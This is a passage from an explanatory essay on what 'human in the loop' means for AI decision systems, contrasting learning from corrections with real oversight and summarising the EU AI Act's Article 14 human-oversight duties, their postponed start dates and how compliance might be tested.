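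The researchers count learning from corrections as a real loop, but not as one designed for oversight. Suppose a coach's corrections steadily reduce a program's error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent over 20 weeks, with 100 decisions a week. The program has learned well, but about 120 wrong decisions will have taken effect during those weeks, and the coach may not have stopped any of them.

A process can have both learning and oversight if its designers specify each one separately. Oversight needs a person who can stop a decision before it takes effect, and a count of the bad decisions that person stops. Learning needs feedback on outcomes, and evidence that later decisions improve. Some decision systems have that feedback. For example, an editor sees how many books each newsletter sells, and a cancer registry eventually shows which scans were misjudged.

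The 2020 framework already addresses part of the objection by limiting the coach to low-risk work, where it is acceptable to correct mistakes after they happen. The objection is strongest when the risk later rises and the firm keeps the coach because it trusts the loop to protect it.

The researchers go too far in claiming that systems that learn from people are nowhere near use in consequential settings. Santander's recruiters and developers spent years revising an algorithm that helped determine which job applications anyone read. The researchers also don't measure how much harm the phrase "human in the loop" does, and they propose surveys and workplace observation as the next step. Their practical advice holds up well without that evidence. Anyone who hears the phrase should ask whether the person is training the machine or checking its decisions, what difference the person makes, and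 who has measured that difference.

### What European law requires

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Openness is not on that list, though a regulator might bring some of it in under context. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate, to do five things:

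- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act is close to the sentinel's role. The framework goes further for open, high-risk processes, where the expert makes the final decision, while Article 14 requires only that she can overrule the machine. The Act is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum.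 Even with this check, two people who have both seen the machine's match first may well make the same mistake.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself because people can underestimate how much a machine influences them, as Glickman and Sharot found. It is also unclear how to check that a firm complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. The first official technical standard supporting the Act covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so it does not help with this. Meanwhile, a firm could plant known errors and count how many its overseers stop, so that an inspector would at least have a measure of their performance.

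The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

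Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that runs a cyclic arrangement keeps revising its system, so it will have to judge when the revisions add up to a significant change and end the exemption.

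"High-risk" in the Act is a legal category and differs from the framework's. Interpreting for diplomats does not obviously fall under any of the areas in the first row, even though a mistake there could be grave, while a program that ranks job applicants may fall under the Act even if its owner considers a bad shortlist a minor problem. Adding a person at the end of the process does not necessarily change that. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance considers how much influence the system actually has, so a recruiter who formally makes every hiring decision may still be using a high-risk system if the system determines whose applications she reads.
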